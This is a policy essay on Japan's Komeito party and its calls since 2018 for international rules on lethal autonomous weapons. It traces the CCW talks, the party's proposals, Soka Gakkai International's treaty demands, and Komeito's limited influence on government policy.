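# Komeito's calls for international rules banning lethal autonomous weapons

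## What would a ban on lethal autonomous weapons involve, and what kind of party is Komeito?

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once switched on, find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further human intervention. Since 2014 governments have discussed whether to prohibit or restrict them, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on particular kinds of arms. Komeito, a Japanese party whose core support comes from the lay Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai, has pressed for international rules on LAWS since 2018. For most of that time it was the junior partner of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), Japan's main governing party, but it went into opposition in October 2025.

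Whether international rules on lethal autonomous weapons would amount to a ban depends on which weapons they cover and whether they are legally binding.

### Which weapons count

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a 2024 attack near the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut in which ten drones flew into a field and killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people killed by a drone that chose its own targets. People selected the area, and software picked out the targets inside it. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

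In 2012, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic proposed sorting such weapons into three types, as Akimoto (2019) explains in *International Regulation of "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems" (LAWS)*. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon fires only on a person's command, as when a pilot on the ground releases a drone's missile. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. Many warships, including Japanese destroyers, carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles this way. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody intervenes after launch. Human Rights Watch wanted to ban the second and third types, while Akimoto uses the term LAWS only for the third.

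States have since produced their own description of LAWS, in a report of 4 September 2026 from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that has worked on LAWS since 2017. The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the key paragraph in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). It describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The description excludes cases where the people who plan or carry out an attack decide its specific target and time, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

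The description's scope depends partly on the word "specific". Before the group adopted the paragraph, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained how he interpreted it, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A weapon falls outside the description if personnel determine the group of targets themselves, for instance by identifying a particular formation. If they name only a category, and the system works out which objects belong to it and attacks them, the weapon is a LAWS. The Bakhmut drones would therefore count as LAWS, though apparently not if an officer had spotted one particular platoon and fixed the moment to strike it, even if the drones and their flight were the same.

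The chair also said that the test is what a system can do. The group had considered proposals to use a weapon's design purpose or primary function instead, but did not adopt them. Read literally, the test covers many on-the-loop weapons, since a naval gun with an automatic mode can kill an aircrew without its operator's intervention, even if the ship's crew rarely uses that mode.

Sari thinks the final wording widens the definition further. The GGE's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) had required weapon and components to be "functionally integrated". A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would fail that requirement, because the battery can fire without the data. The final wording requires only that the parts operate together. Sari doubts In den Bosch's assurance to delegations that the meaning had not changed, because almost any node in a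 network of sensors and software might contribute to an autonomous attack, and so might count as part of a LAWS. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, had judged that an earlier draft did not cover AI software that only advises commanders on targets, such as the software Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. If Sari is right, such software is now less clearly excluded when it can also feed a weapon directly.

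The description only identifies the weapons under discussion, and each proposed ban covers some portion of them. In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposes rules that would outlaw the Bakhmut attack. They would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature.

Japan's government draws the line elsewhere. Its working paper for the United Nations (Japan, 2024) named two kinds of weapon that states must not permit. The first is any weapon that nobody could use in line with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive civilian harm. The second is the lethal autonomous weapon that operates "completely without human involvement", without an appropriate level of human judgment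 and outside any responsible chain of command. It is far from clear that the Bakhmut drones meet this second description, since somebody chose the field and presumably somebody in a chain of command ordered the launch. A government could sincerely support a ban on Japan's terms and still keep the right to deploy such drones.

The underlying disagreement is over human control. Campaigners and many states ask for "meaningful human control", meaning that people keep enough control over the use of force to be responsible for it. How much control is enough remains unsettled. Japan prefers to refer to appropriate levels of human judgment, and noted that control, judgment and supervision each have several meanings. Turkey told the GGE in September 2026 that such terms should not require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Sari (2026) argues against the looser readings in a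 separate working paper, on the grounds that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object under attack. A commander cannot fully meet that duty when the weapon is activated, because nobody yet knows who or what it will select.

### How the convention adds rules, and how one state can stop it

States signed the CCW in 1980, and it took effect in 1983. It is a framework whose working rules are in separate protocols, each covering one class of weapon. A protocol binds only the states that join it. There are five so far, so a treaty on LAWS under the convention would be the sixth. Akimoto records that Kuniko Inoguchi, an LDP legislator and former disarmament ambassador, proposed a "Protocol 6" to the Japanese parliament, the Diet, in December 2017.

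The forum's main advantage is its membership. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the CCW has 128 parties, including all the major military powers, which some other weapons treaties lack. But the CCW works by consensus, so a decision passes only if no state objects. This gives each state something close to a veto at every stage, from setting the GGE's agenda to adopting a protocol.

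Klare and Liang (2024), in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, reported that many delegations at the GGE's August 2024 session supported binding restrictions, that India, Israel, Russia and the United States opposed overly restrictive language, and that the session agreed on very little. Two years later the group adopted a full report, but Austria's delegate complained afterwards that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been lost, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. According to the ICRC, the text lost a broadly supported prohibition on autonomous weapons with unpredictable behaviour.

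On 29 October 2026, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging CCW members to move to negotiations, 日本時事新聞 reported. The United States and Russia voted against it. Either could have blocked the same text alone under the CCW's voting rule, but not under the committee's. In November, the convention's own conference extended the GGE's work to 2028 without a mandate to negotiate a protocol.

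Brazil has argued that consensus must not become an excuse for delay, and that states should explore other routes. The argument for continuing to work by consensus is that a treaty without the states that build these weapons would restrain only the states least likely to use them. Japan takes this view, holding that rules can be effective only if technologically advanced states take part.

Supporters of a ban can point to the protocol on blinding laser weapons that CCW members adopted in 1995. It is widely cited as a ban that came before anyone had used the weapon in war, and it had 111 parties by May 2026. The protocol shows that governments working under the same consensus rule can give up a weapon before their armed forces depend on it.

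The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a weaker parallel for a ban on LAWS than it looks. It prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but lets armies use lasers for range-finding and guidance even if these sometimes damage eyes. Testing for design purpose limited the ban to a narrow class of weapons, and the GGE declined to use that test for LAWS. Engineers can also add autonomy to almost any drone, missile or gun, often through software. After Bakhmut, a protocol on LAWS could no longer come before their first use.

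### From a code of conduct to a prohibition

The talks could produce anything from non-binding promises to a treaty banning a class of weapon. Japan's obligations would depend on the outcome.

| Outcome | Legal force | What Japan would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct | None | Follow agreed good practice on matters such as testing and operator training; it could depart from the code without breaking the law |
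| Political declaration | None | Stand by a public commitment, for example never to field weapons without human involvement; a reversal would carry only a political cost |
| Binding restrictions | Law, once Japan joins | Limit the targets, area, duration and scale of autonomous operations; it could still own and use the weapons |
| Binding prohibition | Law, once Japan joins | Give up the development, acquisition and use of the prohibited class, and withdraw any such weapon already in service |

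The order of the first two rows is approximate, since a detailed code may constrain a ministry more than a vague declaration does. The more important difference is between the second and third rows. A cabinet can endorse a declaration on its own and its successor can drop it, but Japan's constitution requires the Diet to approve a protocol, and a state must give a year's notice to leave one.

For Japan, accepting binding rules would be more a change of form than of content. In its 2024 paper, the government already favoured limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and scale, and repeated that it does not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement. Binding restrictions of this kind, or a narrow prohibition in Japan's own terms, would add little to what the government already says it supports. Yet Japan stated in the same document that the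 outcome should be "not legal bindingness, but rather effective rules", and named codes of conduct, guidelines and political declarations as ways to achieve this. Japan could thus say that the world must not permit certain weapons and still decline to back a treaty against them. A wide prohibition that followed the GGE's capability test could also cover the automatic modes of the air and missile defences on which Japan relies, while any neighbour that stayed out of the protocol kept its own.

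A rule's strictness therefore does not determine its legal force. A politician who calls for "international rules to regulate LAWS" may mean any of the options in the table.

### A party of peace that votes for defence laws

Soka Gakkai founded Komeito in 1964, when Daisaku Ikeda was the organisation's president. The two formally separated in 1970, after a scandal over attempts to suppress a book critical of Soka Gakkai, but Soka Gakkai members are still the party's most reliable voters and do much of its campaign work. Soka Gakkai International (SGI), the movement's global body, campaigns in its own name on disarmament, including LAWS. Komeito governed with the LDP from October 1999 until the coalition's election defeat in 2009, and again from December 2012 until it left the government in October 2025.

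Journalists often call Komeito pacifist-leaning. This fairly describes its rhetoric and many of its supporters, but the party does not oppose Japan's armed forces or the alliance with the United States.

In 1992 Komeito, then in opposition, gave the LDP the votes it needed in the upper house, where it had no majority, to pass a law letting the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, join UN peacekeeping operations abroad. The party remains proud of this, and in its ten-year peace programme, the Peacebuilding Vision, it credits itself with helping Japan overcome its postwar "single-nation pacifism", by which it means the belief that Japan could secure peace by keeping its own forces at home (Komeito, 2025).

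The 2015 security legislation was a harder test. It allowed Japan to use force when an attack on a close partner threatens Japan's survival, even if nobody has attacked Japan. Earlier governments had held that the constitution forbade this. Komeito bargained for tighter conditions and then voted for the bills, while some Soka Gakkai members joined the protests against them. Ten years later, Komeito lists the legislation among its achievements for peace and says it backed the laws "to fortify Japan's alliance with the United States".

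Komeito takes absolute positions on particular weapons. It rejects nuclear arms outright, opposes any arrangement to share American ones, and insists that the government keep to the rule that Japan will not possess or produce them or allow them into the country. Even on nuclear arms, it favors gradual steps. The Vision asks Japan to create the conditions for joining the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, rather than to sign it immediately.

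## What exactly has Komeito asked for?

In 2018 Komeito asked ministers whether Japan intended to build lethal autonomous weapons. In 2019 it asked the government to work for a political declaration or a code of conduct, and in 2025 to work for measures prohibiting the development of such weapons. These requests became firmer over time, but neither the party's 2019 manifesto nor the AI chapter of its Peacebuilding Vision called for Japan to negotiate a treaty.

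### Toyama's questions, 2018

Kiyohiko Toyama, a Komeito member of the lower house, raised LAWS in the Diet three times in 2018, according to Akimoto, who worked from the parliamentary record. On 14 February he asked the defence minister, Itsunori Onodera, whether the government planned to develop them. Onodera replied that the ministry had no such plans, though he noted that LAWS had no agreed definition. He added that the ministry would still look for ways to use AI in defence equipment to keep personnel safe and lighten their work. The foreign minister, Taro Kono, promised that Japan would take an active part in the CCW talks.

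Toyama pressed harder on 9 March, in the lower house's foreign affairs committee. He pointed to China's research on AI weapons and to the SGR-A1, an AI-equipped machine gun that South Korea had installed in the demilitarised zone. He argued that LAWS could bring a third revolution in warfare, after guns and nuclear arms, and that states should regulate them by law before anyone completed one. This is the closest he came to asking for binding rules. But the effect of such rules would have depended on how they defined LAWS. Akimoto classes the South Korean gun as a human-in-the-loop weapon, so a rule confined to fully autonomous weapons would not have covered it.

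The answers Toyama received in March committed the government to very little. Kono said Japan would not create "completely autonomous weapons that are out of human control". Tatsuo Fukuda, a parliamentary vice-minister of defence, said Japan would not develop weapons that domestic or international law prohibits. No treaty prohibited LAWS as such, so Fukuda was promising only that Japan would obey existing law. When Toyama asked about the GGE's August session on 14 November, Kono said Japan would like to participate "positively and constructively" and help states reach a shared understanding.

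Kazuyuki Hamada of the small Party for Future Generations, not Komeito, brought the issue to the Diet in April 2015. Seiichi Kushida of the Japan Innovation Party raised it again on 1 December 2017. Four days later, Kuniko Inoguchi of the LDP proposed a sixth CCW protocol. Her proposal was more specific than anything in Akimoto's account of Toyama's interventions, so at least one legislator in the larger governing party had already gone further than Komeito.

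### A declaration or a code, 2019

On 11 March 2019, two weeks before the Group of Governmental Experts met in Geneva, a Komeito project team took a proposal to Foreign Minister Taro Kono. According to Akimoto, citing the *Japan Times*, the team wanted Japan to lead on international regulation and to help members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agree on something like a political declaration or a code of conduct. Neither would have legally bound Japan.

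The case for asking for so little was reasonable. The United States and Russia were reluctant to accept a ban, and either could block a protocol. Akimoto argues that a declaration could later lead to a treaty, as happened with human rights. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948 and a binding covenant on civil and political rights in 1966. That eighteen-year gap makes the precedent less encouraging, because the technology of LAWS is moving much faster.

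Kono already took the subject seriously. In January he had told the Diet that AI could change war as fundamentally as gunpowder and nuclear weapons had. But in March, the month of Komeito's visit, he also said that AI-equipped arms "could be effective and efficient" for Japan's security. The remark appears in Japan Press Weekly's *Japan should move toward international ban on AI weapons* (2019), a translated editorial from *Akahata*, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper. Kono was speaking of AI-equipped arms in general, so he did not contradict the promise to keep weapons under human control. The editorial itself demanded an international ban, so a stronger position existed in Japanese politics at the time. The Communists were in opposition and did not have to agree a text with the LDP.

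Kaneshige Wakamatsu, a Komeito member of the upper house, argued on 4 April that Japan, as the only country to have suffered nuclear attack, should contribute actively to the international regulation of LAWS. In Akimoto's summary, he did not specify what legal form the rules should take. Akimoto's conclusion that the Diet debates revealed bipartisan support for "legal prohibition" overstates Komeito's position, since Toyama and Wakamatsu spoke of regulation and the project team asked for a document with no legal force.

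Komeito's *参院選重点政策* (2019), its manifesto for that summer's upper house election, devoted two sentences to LAWS. The party aimed for the CCW to agree on a concrete outcome document, such as a political declaration or code of conduct, that left open the possibility of a legally binding document in the future. It also said it would continue to play an active and constructive part in international rule-making, while taking Japan's security into account.

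The manifesto's double negative about a binding document committed Komeito to resist any declaration that ruled out a later treaty, but not to seek a treaty. A government that signed a declaration leaving a treaty possible, and then did nothing more, would have kept the promise. The manifesto still went slightly further than the March proposal as Akimoto describes it, because it mentioned a binding document at all.

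Komeito did not explain which security interests it had in mind. Elsewhere in the same chapter, the party called the American alliance the axis of Japan's diplomacy and security and promised closer cooperation on missile defence, so it was probably thinking of weapons with automatic defensive modes. But the qualification was broad enough to cover almost any exemption the defence ministry might request.

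The definition was also loose. Komeito described LAWS as systems in which AI finds, selects and attacks targets "without meaningful human involvement". The Japanese word for involvement here, *kan'yo*, can also mean participation, and is weaker than "control". Whoever launched the Bakhmut drones was certainly involved in the attack, but Komeito did not explain in the manifesto what would make that involvement meaningful.

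The government had already used much of this language. The promise of "active and constructive" participation closely resembles Foreign Minister Kono's reply to Komeito's Toyama the previous November, and the word "continue" implies that the government was already doing what was needed. LAWS was also not a leading theme of the campaign. It had its own heading, the sixth of eight in the foreign policy chapter, but the party left it out of the chapter's introduction, where it mentioned nuclear abolition, terrorism and cyberattacks.

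### "Specific measures to prohibit", 2025

By 2025 Komeito had given the subject higher priority. Tetsuo Saito, the party's leader, presented the Peacebuilding Vision on 9 May and delivered it to Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba on 13 May. The Prime Minister's Office notice, *Handing Over of the “Peace Creation Vision” from Komeito* (2025), records that Ishiba received the document but includes no response to its contents.

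Regulating AI is one of three priorities among the Vision's seventeen proposals, alongside nuclear abolition and a permanent organisation for security dialogue in Northeast Asia. Komeito promised "regulatory oversight of AI advances" in its summary of the Vision, *From Conflict and Confrontation to Conciliation and Cooperation* (2025), but did not mention LAWS there. In the full version, military AI takes up one paragraph of a chapter that also covers ethical training for AI workers, landmine detection, disaster forecasting and medical care.

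The requests in that paragraph vary greatly in strength. Komeito wanted Japan to "continue to disavow" the development and use of LAWS, which meant keeping an existing government policy. It also wanted Japan to seek progress in the GGE on "specific measures to prohibit the development of LAWS" and to lead other countries towards a consensus.

The word "prohibit" is a real change from 2019, when the party wrote of regulating development. But the Vision is vaguer than the manifesto about the legal form of the rules. Komeito named no declaration, code, protocol or treaty, and "specific measures" could refer to any of these or to parallel national pledges. Although a prohibition normally suggests a binding rule, the government's 2024 paper had already combined one with a preference for non-binding rules, so a minister could have accepted Komeito's sentence without changing policy.

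The focus on development is also unusual. The CCW mainly bans or restricts the use of weapons, and its protocol on blinding lasers prohibits their use and transfer but not their development. A ban on development would restrict more of the work done in laboratories and companies, and would be hard to verify when the autonomy is largely software that engineers could also use in permitted weapons. Komeito did not explain how such a ban would work or say whether the international prohibition should also cover use, although it wanted Japan to renounce both development and use.

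Komeito asked the government to return to the GGE and seek a consensus, which any single state could block. It did not say what Japan should do if that happened. The alternative is for willing states to negotiate a treaty elsewhere, and Komeito does not object to such treaties in principle. In the same Vision, it undertook to prepare the ground for Japan to ratify the nuclear ban treaty, which Akimoto notes 122 countries supported in 2017 although no nuclear-armed state had signed it. Komeito set no comparable goal for LAWS.

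Komeito's request was broader than its 2019 position. It asked the government to advance discussion of international rules for autonomous weapons generally and for "Intelligent Decision Support Systems", the software that helps commanders decide what to attack. A ban on LAWS alone might not cover this software, because an army can use it to produce targets very quickly while a person still approves each strike. The party asked here for discussion of rules that align with international humanitarian law and did not propose a prohibition.

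Komeito's wording on nuclear weapons was much stricter. It asked Japan to reject AI "in any manner" in the use of nuclear arms and in the process of deciding to use them, and to argue for this at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taken literally, this would exclude even a program that only advised a president, so it is stricter than requiring a human in the loop. Japan has no nuclear weapons, so the restriction would apply to other countries, including the United States, whose nuclear forces help protect Japan.

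The party's position sounded firmer in its own news report on Saito's press conference. According to the report, Komeito "categorically rejects the adoption of fully autonomous systems for destructive military actions" (Komeito 2025). This is broader than rejecting lethal weapons, because it would also cover a system that destroys an unmanned radar station. But it is only a one-sentence summary, and the Vision's text is a better guide to what the party asked the prime minister to do.

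### Soka Gakkai International asks for a treaty

SGI has been much clearer about legal form. Daisaku Ikeda, its president until his death in 2023, warned in a 2014 dialogue with the peace scholar Kevin Clements that robotic weapons would keep killing without the possibility of conscience or remorse. At that time he called for an international framework to prohibit their development and deployment, according to SGI's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). In 2018, SGI joined Stop Killer Robots, the main civil society campaign on the issue.

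In his annual peace proposal of January 2019, Ikeda argued that LAWS would create an "ethical disconnect". Drones already separate an attacker physically from the people under attack. A fully autonomous weapon would also remove the attacker from the fighting, so nobody would be there to hesitate, or to feel the remorse that can later help former enemies reconcile. In an interview with the journalist Ramesh Jaura, recorded in *Buddhist Leader Urges Halt to Nuclear and AI Weapons*, Ikeda urged states to agree soon on a legally binding instrument banning all development and use of LAWS. He cited the protocol on blinding lasers as proof that states can ban a weapon before anyone deploys it.

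Ikeda also answered the most common argument against a ban, that precise autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians. He compared it to the search for "clean" nuclear weapons and refused to distinguish good LAWS from bad ones. His answer will persuade people who already think that letting a machine decide to kill is wrong in itself. It does not settle whether such weapons would kill fewer civilians, which matters to anyone who judges a weapon by its results.

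SGI's statement of 23 July 2026 approached the same argument differently, asking whether governments that praise precision would accept such weapons if another country used them against their own people. A defence ministry might reply that, if an attack were coming anyway, it would prefer a precise one. That reply would not address SGI's other objections, which were that the systems can misidentify targets for reasons nobody can reconstruct and that biased software could mark people out for attack because they belong to a particular group.

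The statement's central demand was also narrower than Ikeda's. SGI called for a treaty to regulate autonomous weapons in general and, above all, to prohibit those designed to select and attack people. This followed an ICRC proposal at the GGE in March 2026. By then 70 states had backed a joint statement saying they were ready to negotiate a binding instrument, up from 42 the previous September. SGI hoped that the GGE's report to the CCW conference in November would set out a clear policy of opening negotiations.

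| Statement | Legal form | What the rules would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Komeito's proposal to Kono, March 2019 | Political declaration or code of conduct | Regulation of LAWS |
| Komeito's manifesto, 2019 | Political declaration or code of conduct, with a binding document possible later | Regulation of LAWS development |
| Ikeda's interview with Jaura | Binding instrument | Prohibition of the development and use of all LAWS |
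| Komeito's Peacebuilding Vision, May 2025 | Unspecified | Prohibition of LAWS development; rules for other autonomous weapons and decision-support software |
| SGI's statement, July 2026 | Treaty | Prohibition of systems that target people; regulation of other autonomous weapons |

Komeito and SGI both acknowledge national security, but in different ways. In 2019, Komeito made it a consideration in the rule-making. SGI called it an essential responsibility of every state but still urged states to draw a clear line.

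The timing is consistent with the religious movement having some influence on the party. Toyama began his questions the year SGI joined Stop Killer Robots, and the project team visited Kono less than two months after Ikeda's peace proposal. The timing is equally consistent with the diplomatic calendar, since the GGE met in April and August 2018 and again in March 2019. Politicians with no connection to Soka Gakkai had also raised LAWS before Toyama did.

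The content of Komeito's requests is better evidence about SGI's influence than their dates are. If Komeito had simply taken its policy from SGI, it would presumably have asked for a treaty in 2019, when Ikeda was publicly asking for one. Instead, it asked for a declaration or a code. The two organisations share a moral vocabulary and many members, but SGI is a campaign that can demand the final outcome, while Komeito was then a governing party looking for a step that a foreign minister might agree to take. Komeito says it developed the Vision with diplomatic officials as well as young people, NGOs and scholars, which may help explain why the Vision's paragraph on LAWS fits so well with existing policy. SGI addressed its 2026 statement to the international community and named neither Komeito nor the Japanese government.

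Komeito's request might restrict Japan's armed forces at least as much as SGI's demand. SGI's ban on weapons that target people would allow ships' guns and interceptors that shoot down missiles, subject to any other limits in the treaty. Komeito's requested ban on developing LAWS could cover those same systems under the GGE's capability test.

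## Did Komeito change the coalition government's policy?

Komeito probably didn't change the government's policy much. Japan promised not to build fully autonomous weapons nearly four years before Komeito first asked about them in the Diet, and in 2024 the government still preferred non-binding international rules. The best evidence of the party's influence is from March 2019, when the Foreign Ministry announced its support for an agreed document on lethal autonomous weapons less than two weeks after Komeito had asked for something similar.

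### How a junior partner gets its way

Komeito usually held about a tenth of the seats in the Diet or fewer, but the LDP needed its help in elections as well as its votes on bills. Soka Gakkai is the largest source of organised votes in Japan, and its members helped LDP candidates win close districts. According to *Between Appeasement and Accommodation* (2024), the two parties built their electoral pact into a lasting system, whereas pacts in other democracies tend to be limited and temporary. *Electoral incentives, policy compromise, and coalition durability* (Liff and Maeda, 2018) treats the partnership as an anomaly because a conservative party and a pacifist-leaning one stayed together for two decades.

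This dependence gave Komeito leverage mainly through ruling-party review. By custom, the cabinet sends a bill to the Diet, or makes a major policy change, only after the governing parties' policy bodies have approved it. Komeito could therefore hold up a measure before it reached the Diet. A formal proposal to a minister is a weaker tool, since the minister can accept it without acting on it. A question in a Diet committee forces a minister to answer on the record, which makes an existing promise harder to drop but rarely produces a new one.

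The 2024 dispute over fighter exports shows what Komeito could achieve through review. Japan was developing a fighter with Britain and Italy, and the LDP wanted to let Japan sell it to other countries. Komeito withheld its agreement for months. The Diplomat (2024) reported that Komeito's secretary general, Keiichi Ishii, wanted curbs on exports of deadly arms and called the party a "brake" on the LDP, while an LDP legislator, Kimi Onoda, called the delay "unbelievable".

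The two parties reached an agreement on 15 March 2024. Japan could sell the aircraft only to countries that had signed defence equipment agreements with it and were not directly involved in a conflict, according to The Japan Times (2024). Fifteen countries had such agreements at the time, according to The Diplomat (2024). The parties also limited the change to this one aircraft for the time being, Jiji Press reported.

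Prime Minister Fumio Kishida had already offered a further safeguard: the cabinet would approve the new guidelines and then each sale separately. Officials were believed to have devised this with Komeito in mind, according to Asia News Network's *Cabinet decision to be required each time Japanese fighter aircraft exported* (2024). Because Japanese cabinets decide unanimously and Komeito had a minister in the cabinet, the safeguard gave the party something close to a veto over every sale for as long as it stayed in government.

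Komeito did not stop the exports, which was typical of its role in the coalition. According to the University of Navarra's *Komeito's exit and the future of Japanese pacifism*, the party could moderate LDP initiatives but not fully block them, and it accepted some it disliked, including the dispatch of troops to Iraq. Critics called it subservient. But it could also get its own policies adopted. In 2020 it persuaded the LDP to pay 100,000 yen to every citizen, although the LDP's policy chief had wanted to help only households that had lost income, as Jiji Press reported in *26 Years of LDP-Komeito Alliance Marked by Twists and Turns* (2025).

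The fighter deal sets a reasonable standard for judging the campaign on LAWS. Komeito publicly resisted the LDP's position, the final terms differed from what the LDP had wanted, and reporters at the time named Komeito as the reason. Komeito's known interventions on LAWS, by contrast, were committee questions and proposals handed to ministers. Japan's diplomats can submit a working paper in Geneva without a vote in the Diet, so the LDP did not need Komeito's support for it the way it did for a bill.

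### The promise came first

On 13 May 2014 Toshio Sano, Japan's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, told a CCW meeting that Japan would not develop fully autonomous weapons, as Akimoto records. Sano added that Japan would continue to research non-lethal autonomous technology for defence. In April 2016 the delegation repeated that Japan had no plan to develop "robots with humans out of the loop". When Komeito's Toyama asked in February 2018 whether Japan meant to build LAWS, the defence minister restated this existing position.

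Kuniko Inoguchi, an LDP politician and former disarmament ambassador, had also raised the idea of a treaty with the government. In December 2017, she proposed a sixth CCW protocol and asked the government to support negotiations on legal rules. Masahisa Sato, the state minister for foreign affairs, replied that the government recognised the possible effect of LAWS on security and had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons. In Akimoto's summary, Sato said nothing about the protocol.

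Komeito therefore did not introduce the renunciation or the idea of a legal ban to the coalition. It may also have missed a chance to press for a protocol. According to a commentary in The Japan Times (2020), Komeito had the most power over security policy when LDP factions disagreed. Inoguchi was only one legislator, but she had the expertise to give a protocol credibility within her party. When Komeito's project team went to the foreign minister fifteen months later, it asked for a declaration or a code of conduct instead.

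### March 2019

The project team met Foreign Minister Taro Kono on 11 March. Five days later, government sources told Kyodo News that the policy had changed, as reported in *Japan to back int'l efforts to regulate AI-equipped 'killer robots'* (2019). Japan had previously urged caution about rules because it feared they could hamper commercial AI. It now hoped to play a leading role in writing them, and would tell the GGE that it did not rule out working towards a global ban.

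The resulting working paper, *Possible outcome of 2019 Group of Governmental Experts and future actions* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2019), is dated 22 March, though Akimoto says it was submitted the day before. In it, the ministry called rules on fully autonomous lethal weapons "intrinsically desirable" but said a binding instrument would be difficult to create immediately because states still disagreed about the meaning of "autonomous", "lethal" and human control. For the time being, the ministry favoured an "outcome document" that would set out what states agreed on without ruling out other efforts later. It offered to work on this with France and Germany, which had said they planned to draft a political declaration.

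This is close to what Komeito had requested. The request and the paper both called for Japan to take an active part and for a result within the CCW, and both allowed for a text with no legal force. Because Kyodo reported a policy shift after the request and before the paper, Komeito might understandably claim some credit.

But the ministry had other reasons to act that month. The GGE was due to meet on 25 March, and the ministry's *Press Conference by Foreign Minister Archives March 2019* (2019) shows that a reporter raised the meeting with Kono on 8 March, three days before Komeito's visit. The French and German plan for a declaration was also public, so Komeito and the ministry could each have taken the idea from it. Kyodo's report does not mention Komeito, whereas reporters covering the fighter deal mentioned the party frequently.

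Komeito may also have borrowed some ideas from the government. In its manifesto that summer, the party asked for a declaration or code that left open the possibility of a binding document. The ministry had already made a similar point in March, when it wrote that an outcome document "would not exclude any other efforts in the future". Officials and party members may instead have worked out this position together, since a proposal is more useful to both sides when the minister can accept it.

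The paper was also less of a change than Kyodo's sources had suggested. It does not mention a ban, or the panel of AI experts that they said Japan would request. Much of it explains what the rules should not cover. The ministry wanted them to apply only to weapons that were lethal, fully autonomous and without meaningful human control, and suggested concentrating on systems designed to kill people directly. It argued that wider rules would lead states to evade them. It opposed restrictions on highly automated weapons already in service, and on research merely because someone could divert the results to weapons. It also noted that Japan had told the GGE it intended to develop and operate autonomous weapons under meaningful human control.

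On 29 March, an *Asahi Shimbun* reporter told Kono that the government's new position seemed quite negative about a pact. Kono denied that Japan was rejecting regulation, according to the ministry's transcript, *Press Conference by Foreign Minister Taro Kono* (2019). He said Japan was calling for nobody to develop completely autonomous lethal weapons. But he also spoke of creating "minimum rules" and said that regulation should not hamper the development of AI, which could reduce human error and save manpower.

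Kono did not settle what human involvement would require. He said it might mean a person approving an attack, or only a way to stop everything if the AI ran amok, like the emergency button in a lift. The first standard requires a human decision before anyone dies, while under the second an operator might press the button only after the weapon had hit the wrong target. Komeito wrote of "meaningful human involvement" in its manifesto but did not choose between the two standards either.

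Komeito may have encouraged the ministry to publish a position, or to present it more positively. The visit may have mattered to Kono, who was already interested in the subject. The evidence does not show that Komeito altered the position's terms, which were mostly limits that the defence ministry and Japanese industry could comfortably accept.

### Firmer in principle, no closer to a treaty

Japan wanted an outcome document, but Human Rights Watch judged that the GGE failed to agree on a credible one in August 2019 because Russia and the United States objected. The following month, Human Rights Watch complained that Japan still did not support negotiating a treaty and had not joined the 29 countries calling for a ban. CCW members did adopt eleven guiding principles that year, including one that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. This was a non-binding agreement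 of roughly the sort Komeito had wanted, but the GGE had drafted ten of the eleven principles in August 2018, before the party's proposal.

By 2024 the government opposed the weapons themselves more explicitly. In its May paper, Japan favoured prohibiting all countries' lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement, which went further than Sano's statement about Japan's own plans. Jiji Press reported the paper under the headline *Japan renounces lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), although Japan had already renounced them ten years earlier.

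The government gave two reasons for its position. The first was that if a weapon acts with no human involvement, it may be hard to identify the commander or operator responsible for the result. That would remain true however well the weapon worked. The second was that "at least in the present moment" such weapons could not necessarily ensure compliance with humanitarian law, an objection that better technology could remove. Soka Gakkai's leaders object to letting a machine kill at all, so greater accuracy would presumably not change their minds.

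On legal form, the government moved away from a treaty between 2019 and 2024. In 2019 it said only that states could not agree on a binding instrument immediately, implying that they might later. In 2024 it asked for "effective rules" rather than binding ones, without explaining why a rule could not be both. The need to include technologically advanced states is a reason to keep them in the talks, but it does not show that a code of conduct would restrain them better than a protocol they had also agreed to.

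Japan's language on human control also moved closer to that of the United States, even though Komeito was in government throughout. In 2019 the ministry called "meaningful human control" indispensable and claimed there was effectively a consensus for it. In 2024 the government instead asked for "an appropriate level of human judgment", which closely follows the wording of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and warned that the meaning of "meaningful" might vary from weapon to weapon.

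The new wording fairly clearly came from draft articles on autonomous weapons that Japan and other countries proposed in March 2023. Japan had been submitting joint papers with this group, which included the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and South Korea, since 2022, according to a January 2025 summary by Japan's disarmament delegation. Japan took its 2024 description of the weapons from the draft articles and referred readers to them for details of prohibited weapons, limits on use and accountability. The articles had far more visible influence on Japan's policy in these years than Komeito's proposals did.

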